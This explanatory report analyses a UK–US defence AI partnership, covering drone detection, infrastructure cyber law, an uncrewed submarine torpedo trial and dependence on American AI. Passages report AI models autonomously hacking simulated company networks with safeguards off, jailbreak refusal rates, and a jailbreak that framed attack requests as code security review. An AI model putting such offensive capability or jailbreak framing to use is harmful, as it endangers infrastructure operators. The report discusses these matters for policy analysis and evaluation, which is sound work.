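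The Ministry of Defence has published more about bringing drones down than about finding them. In April 2025 it announced that soldiers had defeated drone swarms in trials of a radio-wave weapon that cost about 10 pence a shot, excluding development costs. The Royal Air Force also has a specialist counter-drone unit, and Britain sent personnel and equipment to Belgium in November 2025 after drone sightings closed airports there. It is not clear how much of the investment plan's £790 million for air defence will go on drone detection.

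There is no known public figure for how many drones the sensors at British bases miss, or how often they mistake birds for drones. Counts of reported incidents are little help, because a base with good sensors will appear to have a worse drone problem than a base without sensors. Someone must also be able to act on a detection. The Armed Forces Bill would give new powers to military personnel but not to guards at civilian airports, who would still depend on the police.

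NATO may soon offer some help with civilian sites. The official in InternetUA's report said the alliance planned to set up a network for energy infrastructure on land within weeks, modelled on the one for cables. Companies would get threat warnings, joint exercises and tools including advanced AI and protection against drones.

The sea and air systems could also be more useful together. Russian intelligence agencies have launched spy drones over western Europe from shadow-fleet tankers since at least 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russian Shadow Fleet Vessels Play a Role in Drone Incursions in EU*. If a tanker stopped for no clear reason 30 kilometres from a coastal air base, a ship-tracking system could alert the base to watch the sky around the ship before its radar detected a drone.

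## Cyber attacks on infrastructure and who defends against them

In describing the partnership, Downing Street mentioned sea lanes and air space but not computer networks, and Burnham did not connect his UN warning about cyber attacks to it. Better tracking of ships and drones would not stop an attacker who breaks into a power company's computers from another country, though many people would assume that a promise to protect infrastructure with AI covers this kind of attack.

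The wording does not exclude cyber defence either, since an intruder in a computer network is also a threat that AI could detect. The offices Downing Street named are better evidence than the wording. They do not include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, the main agencies that help defend civilian networks. Leaving them out would be strange if the two governments were planning a joint programme of civilian cyber defence.

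### Who defends civilian networks

The companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure do most of the work of defending it. Their staff install updates, watch for intruders and decide who can log in. They are also usually the only people who know how to run the equipment by hand if the computers fail.

Regulators set and enforce security rules for some operators. The NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations, warns them about attackers and helps after serious incidents, but it cannot order a private company to install an update. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a similar role. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, but most of its work with companies is voluntary.

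| Task | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Run and repair the network | Operator | Operator |
| Enforce security rules | Sector regulators, such as Ofgem for energy | Sector agencies, such as the Transportation Security Administration for pipelines |
| Give national advice and help | NCSC | CISA |
| Investigate crimes | National Crime Agency and police | FBI |
| Defend military networks | Ministry of Defence | Department of War |
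| Disrupt attackers abroad | National Cyber Force | Cyber Command |

Suppose intruders change the chemical dose at an English waterworks. The company's engineers would switch to manual dosing and tell the regulator, the NCSC would help find out how the intruders got in, and the police would investigate. If the attack came from a foreign intelligence service's server, the National Cyber Force, which the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ run together, might try to disable that server. The army would help only if civilian authorities asked, and it would be more likely to deliver bottled water than to repair computers.

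The American armed forces also concentrate on their own networks and on adversaries abroad. State governors can call on National Guard cyber units, and the Department of War is the lead agency for the security of defence contractors. But neither country's military routinely monitors the computers of civilian power or water companies, and a partnership between two defence ministries would not by itself authorise them to do so.

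### How the two countries already cooperate

The NCSC and CISA regularly publish joint warnings with agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In February 2024 they issued one about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. American agencies had found the group inside the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, and believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Such warnings describe the traces an intruder leaves, so a British water company can search its own records for them.

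Britain and the United States also cooperate on testing AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government had worked with AI companies and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Some of the discussions took place at the UN General Assembly in New York, where Burnham announced the partnership. Narayan's statement was about AI and cyber defence, but he did not mention the partnership or the Ministry of Defence, so the civilian and military work seem to be separate.

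### The law in force and the Bill in Parliament

Britain's main law on the cyber security of infrastructure operators is still the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. They require larger providers of energy, transport, health care, drinking water and some digital services to manage risks and report serious incidents. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, so a company generally cannot break into an attacker's server to recover stolen data.

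American rules vary more by sector. The government tightened them for pipelines after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, but its attempt to add cyber security to water system inspections failed in 2023 after several states and water associations challenged it in court. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement takes effect only once CISA issues detailed rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

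The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 regulations. A civilian department sponsored the bill, which covers systems that support "essential activities", according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists the main additions as data centres, critical suppliers, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' computer systems) and large load controllers. A load controller might manage the charging of thousands of electric cars, so an intruder who switched them all on at once could destabilise the grid.

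Organisations covered by the Bill would have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report some intrusions that had not yet interrupted a service, which could be valuable if a group like Volt Typhoon was hiding in a network and waiting. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, so it was close to becoming law in early December.

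Ministers changed their position on AI. In committee, a minister asked an MP to withdraw amendments about AI because the Bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). By October the government had its own amendment, which would help it investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Most of the relevant companies are American, so using the power could cause friction with Washington.

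MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reports another proposal, to make regulated AI services prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No known test could prove this about a general-purpose model, because a model that can find a flaw to repair it can also find one for an attacker.

The government also proposed to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. American agencies could still receive British reports under this rule. It is less clear whether a military software office such as CDAO could receive them or use them to train a model.

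Even if the Bill passes in December, most of its practical effect may not come until about 2028, because ministers still have to consult on and write detailed regulations, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials first meant to publish the government's broader strategy by the end of 2025 and were now aiming for 9 December. A House of Lords committee had just warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyber attacks.

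One part of the plan, already public, will ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms to hackers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban would give criminals less reason to attack these organisations, but would do little to discourage a state that wanted to cause disruption. It could also slow recovery at a hospital without good backups.

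### The AI Security Institute's tests

AI models improved at hacking much faster in 2026 than governments could change the law. The AI Security Institute measures their hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself.

On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in, and both models did original security research during their attacks. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

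The table shows how quickly the results changed. The spring figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. "The Last Ones" is a small, weakly defended company network, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
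| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |

The conditions in December favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. The result is still alarming, because many small operators have no one watching their networks overnight, and almost anyone can afford $168.

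The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Another test left more doubt about how reliable the models are. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed 62% of the challenges.

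Ordinary users get Astra only with safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

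A power station's machinery may be on a separate network from the company's business computers, with equipment from several decades. But attackers can sometimes disrupt a service without reaching the machinery. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline got into its business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, which led to queues for petrol across the south-eastern United States.

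In November the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* partly attributes the threat to "tech on the cheap", old weaknesses that organisations have not paid to fix. The forecast may already have come true, because the attackers who hit the Department for Work and Pensions that month used AI tools, and government is an official infrastructure sector. Whether the incident counts depends on how much of the attack the AI carried out and whether the affected systems were critical.

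### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same models. Narayan reported that two British government pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, which store programs' source code, across 18 departments. The government is extending the work. The count is a poor measure of how much safer the departments are, because one serious flaw in a payments system can matter more than a thousand minor ones. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also calls the vulnerabilities "potential", so some may have been harmless.

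Defenders who own the source code have an advantage because they can find and fix flaws before release. They lose some of that advantage when they publish a fix, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not updated. AI makes that comparison faster, so operators have less time to install each update.

Installing software fixes is particularly hard for infrastructure operators. A water company may have to stop a pump to update its controller, and must first check that the new software will not change how the pump behaves. If AI finds 100 flaws in a month and the company's engineers can safely install ten fixes a week, they will need ten weeks to fix them all. Some old equipment no longer has a manufacturer to write fixes, so the company can only isolate or replace it.

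Britain is working on faster detection of cyber attacks. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. This programme and another, NERV, are part of a £130 million effort. Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that success will depend on execution as well as technology. That seems right, since an agent that finds an intruder in seconds is of limited use if the operator takes a week to decide whether to disconnect the affected system.

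### What the partnership could add

More joint warnings would add little to what the NCSC and CISA already do. The two defence offices could contribute more by working on military bases, where their ministries already control many of the networks. They could build a copy of a base's power and fuel controls, have one AI system attack it while another defends it, and share what they learn with civilian operators that use similar equipment. This would not require any private company's data.

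The partnership could also connect physical and digital warnings. For example, a ship might slow down above a data cable on the same night that someone repeatedly tries to log in to the cable's control system. Either event could be innocent, and a different organisation would normally detect each one. Software that received both reports could alert the navy and the cable company that they might be facing the same attacker.

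For that, the cable company would have to agree to share its login records, and the NCSC would probably have to be involved. The governments would also need to limit what the software could do on its own. An AI agent meant to prevent a blackout could cause one by wrongly disconnecting an electricity substation on a cold evening, so the operator should normally decide whether to disconnect it.

The hardest question may be what to do with newly discovered flaws. If a shared tool found one in a pump controller used around the world, civilian defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it quickly, but military and intelligence agencies might prefer to keep it secret and use it against an adversary. Britain and the United States each have a process for deciding this, and they could reach different answers. TF RAID and CDAO would need to agree in advance who could tell the manufacturer, and whether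 either country could stop the other from telling it.

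## The torpedo firing from the uncrewed submarine Excalibur

On 13 September 2026, nine days before Burnham announced the partnership, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo off north-west Scotland. Downing Street published news of the firing and the partnership together, but the firing was an AUKUS trial that the US Navy had approved seven months earlier. It was more relevant to sinking submarines than to monitoring cables.

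The launch took place at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre (BUTEC), near Kyle of Lochalsh. The range is in deep, sheltered water, with hydrophones on the seabed that let engineers track a submarine or torpedo throughout a test.

### The vessel and the torpedo

MSubs, a Plymouth company that specialises in automated submersibles, built Excalibur during a three-year programme called Project Cetus. The vessel is 12 metres long and two metres across and displaces 19 tonnes, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Navies class it as an "extra-large" underwater drone, though it is far smaller than Britain's Astute-class attack submarines, which each displace more than 7,000 tonnes.

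The submarine's full name is XV Excalibur, where XV stands for "experimental vessel", and the Royal Navy uses it to test equipment rather than to patrol. It is the largest uncrewed underwater vehicle the navy has tested. The handover took place in December 2025, according to Barton in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*, or in January 2026, according to Naval Today. The navy had therefore owned Excalibur for less than a year when the submarine fired the torpedo.

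The Mk 48 is the US Navy's standard heavyweight torpedo, for use against ships and deep-diving submarines. It weighs about 1.7 tonnes, according to *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026). It is nearly six metres long, about half the length of Excalibur, and has its own engine and sonar. When a crewed submarine fires one, a thin wire usually unspools behind it so the crew can steer it towards the target. British submarines carry a different heavyweight torpedo, Spearfish, so the Royal Navy had no vessel already equipped to fire a Mk 48.

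Reports disagree about which version of the torpedo Excalibur launched. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, follows the specialist website Navy Lookout in calling it a Mod 7, but Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* says it was a Mod 4. The Mod 7 is more likely if Downing Street was right that the United States and Australia developed the torpedo together, because the Mod 7 was a joint project of the two countries and the Mod 4 is an older American design. If engineers connected Excalibur to the older version, they might later have to redo some of the software for the torpedoes that American submarines carry now.

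### Carrying and releasing it

Excalibur carried its torpedo underneath, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine*. A crewed submarine keeps its torpedoes inside the hull and usually pushes them out of a tube with water or compressed air. It is less clear how Excalibur released its torpedo. The simplest method would be to open clamps and let the torpedo sink away from the submarine before the torpedo's engine started.

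The US Navy said the test had proved the "mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon and the vessel. These are three separate problems, and the mechanical one is harder for a 19-tonne vessel than for a large submarine. To hover, a submerged vessel must weigh the same as the water it displaces. A Mk 48 displaces roughly 1.3 tonnes of seawater, but it still weighs between 300 and 400 kilograms under water. Firing it would suddenly remove that load, which would hardly affect an Astute-class submarine. Unless Excalibur took on water or the mount had floats to balance the torpedo's weight, it would start to rise, and it would tilt if the torpedo had not hung exactly below its centre.

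The electrical work is needed because a torpedo gets power and instructions from the submarine through a cable that breaks away at launch. The software has to send those instructions, including how deep to run and where to start searching, in a form the torpedo accepts. The torpedo must also be able to signal that it is ready or that something is wrong. Shephard reports that engineers fitted Excalibur with a specialist management system to fire and control the Mk 48.

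The US Navy's Rapid Capabilities Office approved the work, Project Broadsword, in February 2026, and the launch followed seven months later. *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo* (Uko, 2026) gives the same figure. The British and Americans also used the name Trial Iron, and Shephard reports that the experiment itself lasted three weeks. Seven months is fast, since fitting a new weapon to a crewed submarine or an aircraft often takes years, partly because engineers have to show that it will not endanger the people on board, which was not a concern with the uncrewed Excalibur.

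Among the American participants, Rafidiarimanda lists the navy's undersea warfare staff, a torpedo engineering centre at Keyport in Washington state, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. CDAO is not on the list, and TF RAID did not yet exist when the project began. The firing is therefore little evidence of how well the partnership's two offices will work together, though it is evidence that the two navies can do so quickly.

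### "Live firing" or proof of concept

The Prime Minister's Office called the launch a "historic live firing", but the US Navy described it as a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*).

Both descriptions can be true. Sailors often call a firing "live" when a real weapon leaves the vessel, even if it has no warhead. An exercise Mk 48 normally carries instruments in place of the explosive, and the navy recovers it afterwards to study the recordings. But the American wording is more informative, because most people who read "live firing" in a government press release will imagine an explosion, and Downing Street did not tell them that this was an exercise weapon.

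Rafidiarimanda calls the torpedo "inert". If he means that it had no explosive, his description agrees with the US Navy's. The word can also mean a dummy with no working engine, which crews use to practise loading, and launching one would have shown much less. The term "exercise torpedo" suggests that the torpedo could run under its own power, but the published descriptions focus on the connection between weapon and vessel and mention neither a target nor how far it travelled.

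Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said the test proved that the allies could "seamlessly launch" an American torpedo from a British vessel and supported their aim of "true interchangeability". Interchangeability goes further than interoperability, because it would let either navy attack a submarine with the other's torpedo. The test was a good start towards that aim, but it was some way from seamless. It was a single launch from an experimental vessel, and it followed months of preparation and used a specially fitted control system. A fairer test would be for a different crew to load a second torpedo at an ordinary naval base and fire it a day later.

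### Was it a first?

The accounts differ slightly on what the firing achieved for the first time. According to the Prime Minister's Office, neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. Allison reported that the British claim was about heavyweight torpedoes. Caudle spoke of a first for "allied undersea warfare", which could be true even if the US Navy had already launched torpedoes from its own underwater drones.

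The British claim is the easiest to disprove, since one earlier launch of a small torpedo would be enough. It is plausible, but navies test many weapons in secret, and there is no public register to check. The claim about heavyweight torpedoes is more likely to be true because few uncrewed submarines have been big enough to carry one.

Several older weapons came close to a torpedo firing from an uncrewed submarine. In the late 1970s the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that automatically released a lightweight torpedo when it detected a submarine. The launch was uncrewed and underwater, but it was not from a vessel. In 2021 the US and British navies fired a small missile, the Switchblade 300, from MADFOX, a British uncrewed surface boat, off Portugal (Scott, in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*).

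Downing Street limited its claim to "either country", meaning Britain or the United States. Rafidiarimanda notes that Ukraine has already used armed uncrewed vessels in war, most notably the underwater drone Sub Sea Baby against a Russian submarine in the Black Sea. By Ukraine's account, the drone itself exploded, so it was closer to a slow torpedo than to a vessel that fires one. That attack, on a submarine in a defended harbour, took place before Britain and the United States launched an exercise weapon on a test range.

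### Who gave the order

Public information does not appear to show who gave the order to fire, whether that person was British or American, or whether AI played any part. The Prime Minister's Office presented the firing in a press release about AI but did not say that Excalibur had used AI. Caudle called Excalibur an "autonomous underwater vehicle", but this is a standard name for a type of craft and does not show that the vessel made any decisions itself.

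A person almost certainly gave the order to fire. Staff on a test range have to know where every boat is before a 1.7-tonne torpedo starts moving, and they would have had no reason to leave that decision to an experimental computer. People can also direct Excalibur from far away. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that operators in Australia controlled it in August 2025 while it was under water near Britain. The navy presented this as a communications test, so it does not show how much Excalibur steered itself.

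The table compares the steps of a real attack with what is publicly known about the September test.

| Step | What is known |
|---|---|
| Reach the firing position | Excalibur got there; how far it steered itself is not public |
| Find and identify a target | No target mentioned |
| Decide to fire | Not public; almost certainly a person |
| Prepare and release the torpedo | It worked |
| Hit the target | No hit reported, and an exercise torpedo has no warhead |

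There is no evidence for most of the steps where AI could make a difference. AI could help to recognise a submarine by its sound and tell a Russian submarine from a Norwegian one, but it isn't needed to open a clamp.

Ordering Excalibur to fire would be harder in a war than it was in Scotland, because radio does not reach a vessel deep under water. Excalibur could come up and raise an antenna, which might reveal its position, or listen for a coded sound signal, which carries little information and travels a limited distance. Otherwise the commander would have to approve an attack in advance. If that approval covered any submarine that entered a certain area, and Excalibur picked the target, Excalibur would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive.

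### What AUKUS Pillar II contributed

Pillar II works mostly through joint trials, in which the three countries choose an area of technology, bring their equipment to the same place and find out what fails to connect. In October 2024 the Royal Navy (2024) reported on an exercise with about 30 uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles at Jervis Bay, Australia, where the allies practised controlling one another's systems. Excalibur was controlled from Australia the next year. Pillar II also has a project on launching drones from crewed submarines, and an Astute-class submarine has twice launched and recovered one through a torpedo tube (Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Completes 2nd Trial of SSN UUV Launch-and-Recovery Capability Development*).

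By the time of Broadsword, American and Australian officers had already worked with Excalibur, and all three navies had some practice at connecting their systems, which probably saved time. The "signature project" of May 2026 cannot have started the work, because the US Navy had approved Broadsword three months earlier. Broadsword does fit the May agreement's aim, which Barrett (2026), in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*, describes as payloads that can go on any of the three countries' underwater vehicles. A torpedo is one of the most demanding payloads.

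Pillar II has produced many more demonstrations than equipment in service. Rafidiarimanda says its earlier exercises were partly meant to show that it was delivering something, and he calls the whole effort an experiment that still needs investment and large-scale use. His main counterexample is Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine that Australia developed with the American company Anduril. After trials under AUKUS, Australia decided to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet of them. Pillar II was only partly responsible, though, because Australia and Anduril had been paying for Ghost Shark's development since 2022 under a separate arrangement.

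### The exemption from American export rules

Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), an American company normally needs a licence from the State Department before it sends a foreigner a torpedo, or the drawings and software needed to connect one to a submarine. Even emailing a wiring diagram counts as an export. A licence can take weeks or months, and a change to the design may require another. Two or three such delays would be a serious problem for a seven-month project.

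Since 1 September 2024, an AUKUS exemption has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange much of this material without a licence. Congress told the State Department to grant the exemption once British and Australian export controls were comparable to American ones, and both countries eased their own rules in return. If an engineer at an approved British company asks an approved American supplier what voltage a connector takes, the supplier can answer the same day, unless the connector is on the list of exceptions.

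Those conditions exclude a good deal. A start-up that has never worked in defence must first get approval, which involves security checks. Technologies on the State Department's excluded list, including naval nuclear propulsion, still need a licence. Because the list is long and technical and the penalties for a mistake are severe, a cautious company may apply for a licence even when it doesn't need one. Classified material remains subject to the usual security rules.

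The exemption also does not extend beyond the three countries. British engineers would still need the US government's permission to pass American torpedo data to Norway, which helps Britain track Russian submarines. The exemption removes the need for a licence, but it does not oblige the US Navy or an American company to share anything.

How much the AUKUS exemption helped Broadsword is uncertain. The US Navy did not need it to bring a torpedo to Scotland, because the American government can send its own equipment abroad under a separate provision. The exemption is more likely to have helped the companies involved exchange technical details. In April 2024 the Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for Britain and Australia. That change may matter as much for the partnership's AI work, because a lot of commercial software falls under the department's export rules instead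 of ITAR.

### Torpedoes and the protection of cables

A torpedo is a poor response to most of the threats Burnham's government has described. Nobody will sink a cargo ship for dragging its anchor towards a cable in the Baltic. A Russian survey vessel over a pipeline in the exclusive economic zone may be doing nothing illegal, and firing at it could start a war. Excalibur might still be very useful in both cases as a quiet platform for cameras and hydrophones.

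The case for using an armed uncrewed submarine to protect cables and pipelines is stronger in wartime. Russia's specialised submarines could try to cut several cables at once, and Britain has few attack submarines to guard the cables. An armed uncrewed submarine could wait near a pipeline for days without putting a crew at risk. It might also deter an attack, provided Russia believed that it was there and that someone could order it to fire in time. The Prime Minister's Office linked the test to NATO's "undersea advantage" and did not claim that the test had protected any infrastructure.

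Exercise Lanternfish, a six-week AUKUS exercise that summer, is a much more relevant example than the torpedo firing. The three navies practised protecting seabed infrastructure at sites in the United States and in waters off south-western Australia. British divers used a small remotely operated submersible, the VideoRay Defender, to look for mines and other explosives, according to the Royal Navy (2026). Rafidiarimanda adds that the navies worked on joining a wide range of vehicles and sensors into one surveillance network. This is close to what Burnham told the UN the partnership was for.

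Some of the engineering from the firing could still be used for sensors. A vessel that can hold, power and instruct a foreign torpedo should be able to do the same for a foreign sonar, which is an easier load because it stays attached. If the navies agree on one standard connection, a British vehicle could carry an American sensor one month and an Australian one the next. But the navies could have learned most of this by fitting a sonar instead of firing a torpedo.

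### Will either navy buy armed ones?

Neither navy is known to have ordered uncrewed submarines to carry the Mk 48. Shephard says the firing suggests a shift beyond surveillance, with allied navies interested in using large uncrewed submarines for attack, but it is unclear what they will require.

The US Navy is continuing the experiments with its next project, CUTLASS, which will use Anduril's Dive-XL, a close relative of Ghost Shark. Naval Today reports that the work will cover command and control, and "tactical employment scenarios", meaning how a navy would use such a vessel in combat. The Scottish test left these questions open. Because CUTLASS will use an American-built vehicle, Excalibur's success may not bring MSubs any American orders.

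In Britain the decision is likely to come with the Type 93, a large uncrewed submarine that the Royal Navy has been planning as part of Atlantic Bastion. The navy could buy it unarmed and leave space for a weapon, which would be cheaper at first and put off the argument about control.

The case for arming Excalibur is mostly that a navy could have armed submarines in more places at once. *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K* (Trevithick, 2026) suggests that armed uncrewed submarines could help fill gaps in submarine coverage. Ten of them, for example, could wait at separate points between Greenland and Scotland, while a single Astute could cover only one. Szondy likewise describes them as complementing crewed submarines rather than replacing them.

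However, Excalibur carried only one torpedo, while an Astute can carry up to 38 weapons and has a crew who can listen to a doubtful contact for an hour before deciding what it is. Allied submarines use the same waters and do not broadcast their positions, so mistaking one for an enemy could kill a hundred British or American sailors. If an armed uncrewed submarine broke down and drifted, Russia might also recover an intact American torpedo, and the US Navy may not want to lend its weapons at that risk.

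Atlantic Net offers a simpler division of labour, in which uncrewed vehicles listen and a P-8 aircraft or a frigate brings the torpedo. A P-8 can fly several hundred kilometres in an hour, and its crew can check a contact before attacking it. Arming the vehicles would be most useful where no aircraft could safely go, such as close to Russia's bases, which are far from Britain's cables.

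## Dependence on the United States: the criticism and the replies

British forces already use a lot of American technology, and the partnership would probably bring in more. Critics say Britain loses its sovereignty by relying on this technology. In this debate, sovereignty means a country's ability to use, change and keep running a technology without another country's permission. Very few critics have mentioned the partnership by name. Most are worried about American technology in general, and several made their case before Burnham went to New York.

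### Who has criticised the partnership

The most direct criticism came on 14 October from Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They named the partnership and the August deal with Ukraine as the two main signs of the new government's ambitions for military AI. They also reported fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", which would let a supplier or its government turn a system off remotely, and said some policymakers thought Britain was deepening its dependence on an untrustworthy ally. Cole and Wilkinson expect the reliance to continue and recommend safeguards such as mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI.

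The bluntest headline came from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, which published *UK Ties Critical Infrastructure Defence More Closely to US AI Systems* (2026) the morning after Burnham's speech. The article itself, however, consists of Burnham's statements and quotes no critic. Russia has an obvious interest in portraying the partnership as British weakness, since Russian submarines are among the threats the partnership might help to detect.

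Other critics make broader arguments. Overton's complaint about private contractors covers British military AI as a whole. The think tank IPPR argues in *Diversifying diplomacy* that Britain can no longer assume the United States will guarantee its security, and should identify its chokepoints, the places where another country could block something Britain needs. In July, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concluded that the government could not rely on allies and had to fund start-ups better. These arguments apply to the partnership if it brings in American AI, but they are not evidence about its terms.

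### How Washington cut off two AI models in June 2026

The critics' best evidence that supply can stop comes from civilian AI. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went mostly to organisations the company had vetted, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (New Statesman, 2026).

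The department used its export controls. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sorting millions of users by nationality would have been very complicated, so Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier models.

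Customers had little idea how long the ban would last. Three days after the order, the security concern was still unclear, according to Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an analysis by British lawyers. The trigger turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and tests its models, had found that the jailbreak worked by asking the model to read a program's source code and point out security flaws. Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with so many users.

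Starmer, then Prime Minister, spent the weekend lobbying for Britain to regain access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that if they relaxed the ban, they would probably do so for the whole world, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the European Union was lobbying too. The looser export rules that Britain had as an AUKUS partner did not help.

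The department cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. It withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the jailbreak. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. This chronology comes from the informationmatters newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, which called the episode "the clearest illustration of cut-off risk we have had".

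Accounts differ on what British users lost. The Labour MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The New Statesman judged the disruption minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and few organisations had Mythos 5.

The New Statesman's account is more convincing. Users had Fable 5 for three days and then went without it for 19. A hospital could have started a trial in that time, but it could hardly have come to depend on the model. The order named only the two new models, so most customers could presumably go back to the older version of Claude they had used the week before. There is no public evidence that the British armed forces used either model. If the order had come a year after the release, with Fable 5 built into hospital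 booking systems and company help desks, Carns would probably have been right.

For a military system, the effect would depend on where the software runs. Suppose a naval headquarters has an American program on its own servers that flags suspicious ships, and uses a frontier model in an American data centre to summarise the alerts. If Washington cut off both, the summaries would stop immediately. The ship-tracking program would keep running, but without updates it would miss more hostile ships as their crews changed tactics. Di Cooke warns in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a system that tested well can fail six months into service. A cancelled login or a missing update would therefore work as a kill switch, without any need for a secret button.

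The best reply is that the June order was short, had a specific cause, affected Americans too and was not a punishment for Britain. It also applied to only one company, so a British organisation could have moved to a model from OpenAI or Google the same afternoon if its software allowed the switch. This reply is adequate for routine IT support but less reassuring for a defence ministry, because Washington could apply the same law to OpenAI and Google, and because Britain lost access without having quarrelled with anyone.

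### Updates, data and permitted uses

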